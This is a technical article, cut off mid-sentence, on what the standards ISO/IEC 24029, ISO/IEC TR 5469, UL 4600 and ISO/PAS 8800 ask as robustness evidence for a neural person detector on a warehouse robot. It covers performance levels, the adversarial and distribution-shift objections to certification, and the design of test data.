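# Robustness evidence for neural person detection: what ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

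## Person detection as a safety function, and two objections to certifying it

A person detector is a neural network that locates people in camera images. It learns to do this from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A mobile robot that shares a floor with people has to stop when somebody is in its way, and it can use a person detector to tell when to stop. If the stop depends on the detector, the detector is part of the robot's safety equipment, so someone has to produce evidence that it works well enough and someone else has to judge that evidence.

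Functional safety is the established engineering discipline for such questions. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general. Machinery builders usually work with one of two narrower standards, ISO 13849 or IEC 62061.

### From camera to brakes

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical national edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, follows IEC 61508 in defining a safety function as one intended "to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. For a robot that could run into someone, the hazardous event is the collision, the safe state is standstill, and the safety function is the protective stop.

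Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, divides a safety function into input devices, logic and final devices. In a camera-based protective stop, the camera and the person detector form the input. The logic checks whether a reported person is inside the stopping zone, and the final devices cut the drive and apply the brakes. The required level of dependability applies to the whole chain, so neither a good detector nor good brakes can make up for a weakness in the other.

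A person-detection chain can fail even when its sensors pick the person up. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recount in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the car's sensors had registered her in some form for more than five seconds, but the classification kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and other, and the car never worked out a path for her.

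Driverless industrial trucks, such as those used in warehouses, have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4. The current edition (ISO, 2023) lists autonomous mobile robots among its examples, and a revision is in draft (ISO, 2026). *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), from the certification company TÜV Rheinland, compares the previous edition with the European standard it replaced. The European standard required the detection system to generate a signal that enabled the truck to stop. The 2020 edition requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so an assessor has to examine detection and braking together. Both must reach performance level d, which is explained below. Much of the truck's usefulness depends on personnel detection. With more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, a truck may travel at its rated speed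 while detection is active. With detection muted and the same clearance, the limit is 0.3 metres per second, and the standard classes the area as an operating hazard zone instead of an ordinary operating zone. The standard does not cover people who step sideways into the truck's path.

The builder has to write a specification of the safety function before designing anything. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the specification includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction it must produce, the required performance level, the permitted response time, the demand rate (how often the function has to act) and the conditions for a restart.

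### An invented warehouse robot

The following robot is invented, and its figures come from no real product.

- It carries loads through a warehouse whose staff walk the same aisles.
- Its protective stop relies on a person detector.
- The protective stop must reach performance level d.
- It meets a person in its stopping zone 10 times an hour.

ISO 13849 applies to functions that have to act more than once a year, which is already high demand under the standard. At ten demands an hour, a stop that nearly always works would still fail often enough to hurt someone.

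### What performance level d demands

Safety integrity means how dependably a safety function must work. ISO 13849 grades it in performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 in safety integrity levels (SIL). Each grade corresponds to a band for the frequency of dangerous failures. For the protective stop, a dangerous failure is one that leaves the robot driving towards a person. A needless stop in an empty aisle is a nuisance and does not count. Lundteigen sets the two scales side by side:

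| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

Level d therefore allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Engineers long called this quantity the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 renamed it the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, but engineers still abbreviate it as PFH.

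The number covers only random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a memory cell dying. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of parts is fairly steady, so an engineer can calculate with it. The engineer keeps the effect of these failures inside the band by choosing reliable parts, adding a redundant channel and building in diagnostics that find a fault before it matters.

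A systematic failure, in the definition TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like. If the braking software has a sign error, for example, every robot running it fails in the same situation, and replacing the circuit board does not help. Redundancy does not help either if both channels run the same code.

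Standards address systematic failures mainly by requiring a disciplined development process. ISO 13849-1 requires a functional safety plan and a software life cycle in which each phase ends in a review or a test. The aim is to leave no faults in, and nobody has to estimate a failure rate for any that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the principle behind this approach as near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them. Testing alone cannot replace that understanding at very low failure rates, because the tests would take impractically long.

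### Why a trained network fits badly

Conventional safety software starts from a written specification. A programmer implements each statement, a tester checks it, and a reviewer can trace the code back to its requirement. Nobody can write such a specification for the detector's main task. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates the difficulty by asking how one would specify that an image contains a car. Developers of a person detector instead collect images, mark the people in them and train a network until its outputs match the marks, so the choice of training data takes the place of the specification.

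That specification has gaps, because no one can collect every combination of person, posture, light and background. For inputs that fall in these gaps, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two answers. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty meeting this assumption. A model can also learn the wrong feature. One system meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

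The lack of written requirements also makes weaknesses harder to fix. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to keep countermeasures separate so that they can verify each one by itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains why this fails for a neural network. If developers add images of crouching workers to fix one weakness, the extra training also changes how the network responds to everyone else, so they cannot test the effect of the new images separately.

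A missed detection caused by the network itself is a systematic failure by the definition above. Suppose the invented robot's detector fails to report a worker kneeling beside a rack in poor light. The network is a fixed computation, so the same image will produce the same miss every time, on every robot in the fleet that runs it. Only retraining or some other design change will fix this. Hardware faults can also cause misses.

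Seen from the warehouse floor, such misses look random all the same, because the scenes vary from one encounter to the next. It helps to separate the two ingredients. Let M be the set of scenes in which the detector fails to report the person in time for the robot to stop, and let P(M) be the share of encounters in a given workplace that fall in M. Training settles M, and the workplace settles P. With 10 encounters an hour, misses alone cause dangerous failures at a rate of

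10 × P(M) per hour.

To keep this below 10⁻⁶, P(M) must be below 10⁻⁷, or one miss in ten million encounters. Failures of the camera, the logic and the brakes also count toward the same limit.

Putting a miss rate into the PL d band in this way goes beyond usual practice, because safety engineers have generally used such statistics only for random hardware failures and for software with a long record of use. TR 5469 describes extending them to the operating environment as relatively novel. It also notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. DGUV points out that the software requirements in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contain nothing specific to AI.

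Engineers usually deal with a component that nobody fully understands by putting a simple, well-understood guard beside it. This works when the unsafe condition is easy to measure. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside permitted airspace, whatever the AI flying it does. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that perception is harder, because a guard against overlooked people has to perceive people, or at least obstacles, itself. They see a choice between conventional guards, which engineers can assure but which intervene crudely, and learned guards, which have the same problem as the detector they check.

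### The adversarial objection

Two objections say that no evidence could justify certifying such a robot, that is, having an independent body confirm that its protective stop reaches the required level. One of them starts from deliberately chosen inputs:

1. To reach PL d, the protective stop must fail dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times an hour, in the robot's intended use and in any misuse that its builder can reasonably foresee.
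2. Some input, such as a computed pattern printed on a jacket, reliably makes the detector miss the person.
3. How often that input turns up depends on what people choose to do, and the frequencies in the test data set no limit on it.
4. Someone who presents it at every encounter makes the protective stop fail 10 times an hour, which is ten million times the limit.
5. So no failure rate below 10⁻⁶ holds for this robot, however well its detector does on ordinary images.

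In the notation above, M is not empty and somebody can steer encounters into it. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about physical patterns, a particular detector and a particular camera, and only experiments with patches can settle it. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. TR 5469 treats the threat as significant, and says that good practice for non-AI systems is not enough against inputs that make a model compute a wrong answer while its software runs correctly.

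One could also reply to premise 3 by doubting that anyone would wear such a pattern. A worker who wears it mostly endangers himself, and TR 5469 allows that protection may be unnecessary in some cases where the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. That allowance does not cover a jacket that someone else hands out, or a pattern that gets into the warehouse by accident on ordinary clothing. People also defeat safety devices that slow them down, often enough that ISO 13849-1 now requires designers to minimise the motive for doing so. Who is responsible for dealing with a hostile pattern depends on whether it counts as foreseeable misuse or as a security matter. ISO 13849-1 excludes IT security, and TR 5469 does not cover how to control malevolent action, although it does call for functional safety to hold in the presence of AI-specific threats.

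### The distribution-shift objection

The other objection is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those its developers used to train and test it. This difference can arise without an attacker.

1. The miss rate P(M) depends on the mix of scenes as well as on the detector.
2. A tester measures it on a sample from one mix, the test data.
3. The warehouse supplies a different mix, and that mix changes over time.
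4. Unless something limits the difference between the two mixes, the measured rate sets no limit on the rate in use.
5. So a measured rate, however low, does not show that the robot keeps below 10⁻⁶ in its workplace.

Even small differences between the test data and the scenes met in use matter. Suppose one encounter in a thousand involves a kind of scene that the test data left out, and the detector misses the person in 1 percent of those. That alone gives a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, a hundred times what PL d allows for the entire function. Such differences have ordinary causes. TR 5469 mentions seasons, lighting and a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical behaviour. The National Academies add training on simulated images, and a change that makes a formerly rare case common. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to gain it on frequent ones, so the detector loses accuracy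 on the cases with the least test data.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which concerns a limit that somebody might be able to supply. A warehouse is an easier environment than a city street. The National Academies accept that an industrial robot or a warehouse vehicle can have a reasonably predictable environment, and an operator can control the lighting, the floor plan and even people's clothing. But the National Academies also find that the validity of machine-learned components depends on assumptions about variation that nobody can check before deployment.

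Both objections concern robustness, the ability of a system to keep its level of performance when conditions vary, but they call for different evidence. Controlled lighting does not protect against a printed jacket, and a detector hardened against patches may still fail when the company changes its uniforms. Robustness also has a narrower sense, in which a network is robust if small changes to its input do not change its output abruptly. A detector that never reports anybody would meet this definition, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people really want accurate perception rather than this kind of stability.

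### The four documents

Four documents describe evidence that bears on these objections, and they differ in scope and in force:

- ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on using AI in and around safety functions.
- UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products by means of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
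- ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

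## Which documents apply, and what force each has

Technical standards have force only when a law, a customer's contract or a certification body relies on them. A certification body can only check a product against requirements, so it cannot base a certificate on a document that contains none.

ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind three of the four documents, signal this by the type of document they publish:

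- An International Standard can contain requirements and has been through the full approval process.
- A Technical Specification (TS) can contain requirements too, but covers a subject that is still developing.
- A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent need before a full standard is ready. It has a limited life, after which ISO converts or withdraws it.
- A Technical Report (TR) contains only information.

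### What each document covers

ISO/IEC 24029 has two published parts. Part 1 is a technical report from 2021 that surveys ways of assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), is an International Standard that explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a defined set. A third part, on statistical methods, is close to publication. National bodies commented on the draft in early 2026, and ISO/IEC has since registered the final text for formal approval.

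The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies to neural networks in any product, including those in the warehouse robot. However, it covers only the analysis, so conformity with Part 2 would show that a builder carried out a proof properly, but not that the proven property is enough to keep people safe.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It applies across industries. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes it as guidance and best practice without mandatory force because it is a technical report. IEC 61508 ranks three ways of reducing risk: an inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the report offers methods only for AI in guards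 and protective devices, which include protective stops.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024. It applies only to electrical and electronic systems in series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that arises from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, and describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim. It deals mainly with machine learning in general and does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

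Carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside two older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, assigns systematic faults and random hardware faults in vehicle electronics to ISO 26262, the functional insufficiencies of complex sensors such as cameras to ISO 21448, and the AI system and its models to ISO/PAS 8800. The first step is to decide which parts of the design ISO 26262 still governs. A warehouse robot builder who borrows from ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has to replace its links to the two older standards with links to ISO 13849 or IEC 61508, and no one has published an official mapping.

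UL 4600 comes from the US standards organisation UL. Its third edition dates from 2023 and is still the one cited in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI published in October 2026. In practice the standard is used mainly for self-driving cars, though its full title, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, could also cover mobile robots. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends it for building safety cases for autonomous vehicles, including fully driverless ones, and offers both certification and self-assessment. For robots, UL Solutions recommends IEC 61508 at SIL 2, ISO 13849 at PL d, and UL 3115, its own outline for evaluating AI-based products. The company sells all of these assessments, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them, but its recommendations do show which certificates a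 robot builder can buy.

| Document | Type | Reaches the warehouse robot? | Can a body certify against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Technical Report | Yes, as background | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | International Standard | Yes, for one kind of analysis | The analysis, at most |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Technical Report | Yes, and it includes a warehouse example | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Publicly Available Specification | No, road vehicles only | For vehicles |
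| UL 4600, third edition | Standard | By analogy; vehicles are its main use | Yes, mainly for vehicles |

None of the four documents can therefore be the basis for certifying the robot, which has to be certified to ISO 3691-4 for the truck and to ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 for the protective stop. The four documents help to explain why the evidence about the network should convince an assessor who works with those standards. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, takes the same view of factory AI in general, telling a workshop in May 2026 that AI in manufacturing still has to fulfil the current safety and security standards. He is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508, but was speaking for himself.

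### The successors

ISO and IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. In May 2024 the committee divided the specification into three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application.

A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is responsible for the work. In the proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC kept the three uses of AI that TR 5469 deals with and added general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The addition is relevant to the adversarial objection, because neither the safety standards nor the security standards fully cover a person who prints a hostile pattern on a jacket. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, builders are to apply the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards,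 so the robot's protective stop would still have to reach PL d.

The three parts of TS 22440 were still in progress when Belliardi listed them in May 2026, as was a third edition of IEC 61508. The most precise record is for the part containing the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, whose committee draft closed for comment in April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage and more votes follow, so a builder who needs a certificate in the next few months cannot count on TS 22440.

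Using AI in a safety function is still hard to defend, according to Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a safety mailing list, he wrote that if he had to defend such a use today, he would expect people to ask why he had taken the risk. He could also imagine a time when he would have to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. He noted that people disagree about whether that time is still to come, has already come for simpler applications, or will never come.

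ISO/PAS 8800 is also being replaced. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and at first planned to divide it into parts that would remain publicly available specifications. ISO abandoned the proposal for Part 2 in March, and its catalogue now lists Part 1 as abandoned too. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two new projects as full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, for general requirements and a safety life cycle. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. Registration only starts the work, so the 2024 edition will stay in use for some time. The new standards still cover only series production road vehicles, so they will not apply to a warehouse robot.

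### Usage levels and technology classes

Clause 6 of TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems by usage level, meaning what the AI does in relation to the safety function, and by technology class, meaning how far known methods can assure the AI. The definitions below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, and the warehouse examples are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a warehouse robot |
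|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decision automatically | The person detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decision automatically | A network reports that a lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A network proposes the stopping rules that ordinary software then carries out |
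| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A network helps to develop the lens check |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The detector slows the robot early, so that a laser scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network counts stock on a separate computer |

The same detector can therefore be at level A1 on one robot and level C on another. If a laser scanner alone provides a protective stop that meets PL d, the detector only changes how often the scanner has to act. This fits level C, which in TR 5469 is meant for AI that clearly helps reduce risk but whose failure does not affect whether the risk is acceptable. The invented robot has no scanner, so it does not stop if the detector misses a person, and the level is A1.

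Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II is for AI that needs more than those standards, when engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III is for AI when they cannot identify such requirements and methods.

Different elements of one component can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network belong to class I because engineers can review them under IEC 61508. TR 5469 also allows class I for a trained model with few enough parameters for engineers to understand and verify them, such as a simple linear function. Neural networks often have too many parameters for this, and under TR 5469 deep learning models, including the invented robot's detector, are expected to fall into class II or III.

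The two axes meet in the report's Table 1, which looks like this once its identical rows are merged:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements | No appropriate set of properties and methods was known at publication |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same | Same |

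The table in ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives five of the six usage levels the same entry, "an appropriate set of requirements". A detector that decides alone whether to brake therefore gets the same entry as a network that helped an engineer during development. According to a footnote, the builder establishes these requirements from the concepts of existing standards and the considerations in the report's later clauses. The surrounding text adds that the effectiveness of the extra methods differs between usage levels, but does not explain how. For the invented robot, the table settles only whether to proceed. If the detector is class II, the builder may go on and look for requirements. If it is class III, the report identifies no way to make it safe enough at level A1.

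Another footnote limits levels A1 to C to networks that learn only during development, so the table would not cover a detector that kept learning in the warehouse.

### The warehouse robot in Annex B.3

Annex B of TR 5469 works through two examples, one of which closely resembles the invented robot. This example is a mobile platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse, and the annex classifies it as a driverless industrial truck under ISO 3691-4. Its safety functions are an emergency stop, a protective stop, speed limitation and muting (the temporary suspension of a safety function). Only the protective stop uses machine learning. The annex assumes that the safety functions are independent of each other and isolated from the software that navigates and takes orders.

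The stop works in these steps:

1. Cameras around the robot supply images.
2. A neural network turns each image into a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is visible at each point.
3. Conventional software converts the depth image into a three-dimensional view of the scene.
4. A check determines whether something violates the safety conditions.
5. If so, the motor receives a protective stop signal.

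The annex rates the network A1 because it is part of a safety system and can make its decision automatically. The annex does not consider the other components, on the grounds that existing standards are enough to validate them.

The annex follows the procedure in clause 7 of the report to find the class. The builder chooses desirable properties, assigns each to the stages at which it matters (acquiring data, training, or producing outputs), and then finds methods and acceptance criteria for each. For the warehouse platform, the annex lists specifiability, domain shift, verifiability, robustness, interpretability and transparency. Its mapping table lists explainability instead of transparency, and marks twelve combinations of property and stage as relevant.

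The annex analyses one of the twelve, verifiability at the output stage. It covers how to assess the network's performance, how that performance relates to existing safety standards, and how to tell whether the verification is accurate and when it is complete. The suggested evidence includes performance figures for single pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, along with test plans, independent review and stopping criteria fixed in advance. The annex gives no values for any of these.

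It then states that the same analysis applies to the other properties, finds available methods for them, and therefore concludes that the network belongs to class II.

### Is class II earned?

The conclusion depends on the eleven combinations that the annex does not analyse, including domain shift and robustness, which correspond to the two objections to certification. The domain shift question is what happens if the deployment environment differs from the training environment. The robustness question is how the network handles input changes that come from hardware, the environment, operational changes or ageing. The annex answers neither. The robustness question does not mention attackers, although the annex's other example, a camera network in a car, includes a question about malicious changes. In that example too, the annex analyses only one of twelve combinations, how to specify the training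 data, and arrives at class II.

Oddly, the mapping also marks robustness as relevant when the robot acquires data and when it produces outputs, but not during training. Elsewhere the report describes how developers can build in robustness during training, for example by adding adversarial images to the training data.

A defender could answer that Annex B only illustrates a procedure. Twelve full analyses would make a very long annex, and TR 5469 is an informative report, so its examples are not binding. On this reading, Class II means only that suitable methods exist for this kind of network. The builder of a particular robot still has to apply them and may pass or fail.

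The definition of class II requires more than a list of available techniques. The methods have to achieve "the necessary risk reduction", and how much is necessary depends on the function. The annex gives no performance level for its invented robot platform, but it classifies the platform under ISO 3691-4, which requires PL d for personnel detection. The annex would therefore have to name methods that can support a miss rate as low as the platform needs. A technique may improve robustness a little and still leave the miss rate a thousand times too high. Annex C of the same report says that ensuring robustness in machine learning "is currently a difficult problem", and for demanding applications it expects some numerical or formal analysis of stability.

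So the annex assumes class II. Its procedure, as the annex carries it out, could not have led to class III, because a network with no adequate defence against domain shift would have gone through the same steps and been rated class II.

Even a well-founded rating for the platform in Annex B.3 would not transfer to a person detector. A depth network has to report the distance to a surface, whether that surface is a kneeling worker, a pallet or a worker in an unusual jacket, and engineers can check the result with another instrument. A person detector has to recognise the worker as a person, which nobody can specify completely, and a pattern that makes it miss somebody need not affect the distance at all. The depth network is therefore the easier case for specifiability and verifiability, but this does not show that it is safe from patches or a changed environment.

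For the invented robot, level A1 is certain, but the builder has to support the claim to class II. The builder could reasonably do so by completing the table that Annex B.3 leaves open, with a method, a threshold and a reason why meeting the threshold contributes to PL d for every relevant property and stage. According to TR 5469, such thresholds should be part of an overall acceptance argument that agrees with general criteria for tolerable risk. If the builder cannot fill in the rows for robustness and domain shift, the right rating is class III. Under Table 1, the detector could then be used only at level D, for example alongside a laser scanner that provides the protective stop by itself and that the detector cannot affect.

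### Who asks for the evidence

Annex B.3 uses two sensor standards as points of comparison for the network. The IEC 61496 series contains requirements and tests for electro-sensitive protective equipment such as light curtains and laser scanners. IEC TS 62998-1 is a technical specification for sensors that protect people, and it is useful for sensor types that have no product standard. The annex includes a question about how the network's requirements correspond to those in the two standards, and suggests documents that trace one set to the other.

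Detection capability is harder to demonstrate for a neural person detector than for a laser scanner. A scanner responds to an object's size and reflectance, so its maker can use a test piece with defined values of both. A person detector responds to whatever features it learned from its training images, and may ignore a test cylinder altogether. Its builder instead needs a set of images or live trials, with an argument that they represent the people in the warehouse.

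In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, adds legal requirements when it replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand external influences, including malicious attempts by third parties that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A manufacturer can therefore no longer treat a hostile pattern as only an IT security matter. The regulation also requires a third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is open to interpretation whether this wording covers a detector that is frozen before delivery, as TR 5469 expects at level A1, and changes only when the manufacturer retrains it.

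Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers have to address. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI inside regulated products. A robot builder should check in the amended text whether Article 15 binds machinery directly or only through the Machinery Regulation.

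## Defining the operating domain and the test data

Test results for a person detector apply only to the kinds of scene in the test, so the builder has to describe the robot's working conditions before anyone collects images. Analysts derive this description from the hazard analysis by turning the hazards into attributes of the environment and setting a range of values for each attribute. They then gather data for combinations of values and check that the data match the description.

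### From hazards to attributes

A hazard analysis lists and rates the ways in which a machine can cause harm. Every hazard of the protective stop ends with the robot hitting somebody, so the analysts look for circumstances that make a person hard to detect. In the invented warehouse, a picker may kneel to reach the bottom shelf, a driver may step out from behind a pallet, a lamp may fail above an aisle, or somebody may faint and lie on the floor. The analysts therefore include posture, lighting and occlusion (how much of the person something else hides) as attributes.

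According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, analysts can find such events in the hazard list of the machinery standard ISO 12100, in the history of similar systems, in brainstorming with users, and in exceptional cases from early trials. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), an account of ISO/PAS 8800 by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, also recommends structured methods. In a hazard and operability study, for example, analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. By applying "no" to posture, they would identify the case of a data set in which nobody is lying down. The method takes a lot of labour, and its results depend on the analysts' judgement.

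UL 4600 requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable way of drawing it up. Its published scope describes its lists of prompts as non-exhaustive. It expects design teams to add whatever is relevant to their product and its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions the product was designed for. The scope also includes foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, which gives an assessor a reason to ask at this early stage about clothing patterns designed to fool the detector.

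For road vehicles, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) provides a taxonomy of ODD attributes, from road types and junctions to weather and illumination. A warehouse builder can borrow the entries on illumination but has to replace the junctions with aisles and loading doors. For the invented robot, the result might look like this:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
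| Lighting | bright, normal, dim, strong backlight from a loading door |
| Posture | standing, bending, kneeling, lying down |
| Clothing | high-visibility vest, dark work clothes, light work clothes, long winter coat |
| Occlusion | fully visible, partly hidden, mostly hidden |
| Distance | near, middle, far |
| Background | empty floor, racks, stacked pallets |

### What counts as a domain

The vocabulary for such a table comes from ISO/IEC 24029-2. The 2022 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment" and a bounded domain as a "set containing a finite number of objects".

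Requiring a domain to be finite rules out very little. The draft's example of a bounded domain is the set of all valid 8-bit colour images with n pixels, which has 256³ⁿ members. For a one-megapixel camera, that number has more than seven million digits, and nearly all of the images would look like noise. The useful limits come from the attributes, so ISO/IEC adds that these need clear definitions, that the description must be sufficient for the system to do its task, and that the training data should be representative of the data in use. In one of the draft's examples, a face detector's domain includes only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, and the detector typically needs more than 70 percent of the face to be visible.

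"Dim" and "partly hidden" need numbers of the same kind. The hypothetical robot's builder might define dim as 20 to 50 lux at floor level and partly hidden as 40 to 80 percent of the body in view. If the domain's lower limit is 20 lux, somebody has to guarantee that the aisles never get darker, or the robot has to detect the darkness and stop. In its guidance on autonomous vehicles, the University of York asks for evidence both that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions and that it detects when they no longer hold.

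Limits can also hide a hazard. If the builder counts only people who are at least 40 percent visible, the detector's results improve, but the protective stop no longer covers a picker whose legs stick out from behind a pallet. An assessor should compare every limit with the hazard analysis and check what protects the people each limit excludes.

The domain describes the images that reach the network, so it includes variation caused by the camera's mounting height, its exposure settings and dust on the lens. The ODD would leave these out because it describes the warehouse in which the robot works.

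Under TR 5469, the builder can define the domain as either a space of possible inputs or a profile of real-world use. For example, an input space may include a person lying in a dim aisle, and a profile also gives how often this happens. A coverage check needs only the input space, but the miss rate P(M) also depends on the profile.

### Four criteria for the data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 ties the training and test data to the hazard analysis through four criteria. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition they amount to these questions:

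- (a) Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
- (b) For each risk, do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
- (c) For each of those situations, are the test data large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely?
- (d) For each of those situations, do the results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case?

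For the worker who has fainted, criterion (a) requires images of people lying on the floor, and (b) requires such images in different light, clothing and aisles. Criterion (c) requires enough of these images, showing different people on different days. Under (d), the detector should still detect the worker when the camera shifts by a few centimetres.

No builder can satisfy (c) literally, because a network with millions of parameters has too many possible states to enumerate. TR 5469 gives a more practical version, which bases the amount of test data on the intended risk reduction, the amount of training data needed, and the complexity of the domain. The number of images needed to support a given failure rate is a statistical question. Even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, so meeting (a) and (b) shows only that the builder tested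 the right situations.

Annex C has a table of measures for three levels of requirement, where each level includes the measures for the levels to its left. Most of the annex comes from the 2022 *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST has since published a fourth edition, so the annex reflects older advice.

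| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking data to hazards (C.2) | Record the main causes of lost safety and derive data attributes from them | Document the risks to the whole system, the input attributes behind them, and what makes the environment hard for machine learning | Study past examinations, including other people's; apply methods such as fault tree analysis |
| Coverage (C.3) | Include some data for each attribute tied to a major risk, and for combinations of risk factors | Reach pair-wise coverage, in principle, for particularly relevant risk factors | Set a coverage standard for each risk, such as pairs or triples, according to use and severity |
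| Diversity (C.4) | Check sources, sampling and amounts for bias, and record the steps against it | Estimate how often each value or case occurs, compare the data with the estimate, and check diversity within each case | Measure coverage within each case, for example by looking for correlations that the listed attributes do not explain |

Annex C does not map these levels to performance levels or SILs. A builder who applied only the low measures to a protective stop at PL d would need a good argument for doing so. The annex also allows the builder to loosen the coverage standard when there is too little training data, but the builder must then record what the system integration tests will check against the original standard. For the fainted worker, one such test could be to place a dummy on the warehouse floor and drive the complete robot towards it.

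### Counting the combinations

The table for the invented warehouse has three attributes with four values each and three with three values each, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a test set with every combination for pedestrian detection at the car supplier Bosch, because there are so many attributes.

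Combinatorial testing gives a weaker guarantee than full coverage. In pair-wise coverage, every pair of values from two different attributes appears in at least one test case. In three-way coverage, the same holds for every triple of values from three different attributes.

The number of value pairs in the warehouse table is made up of:

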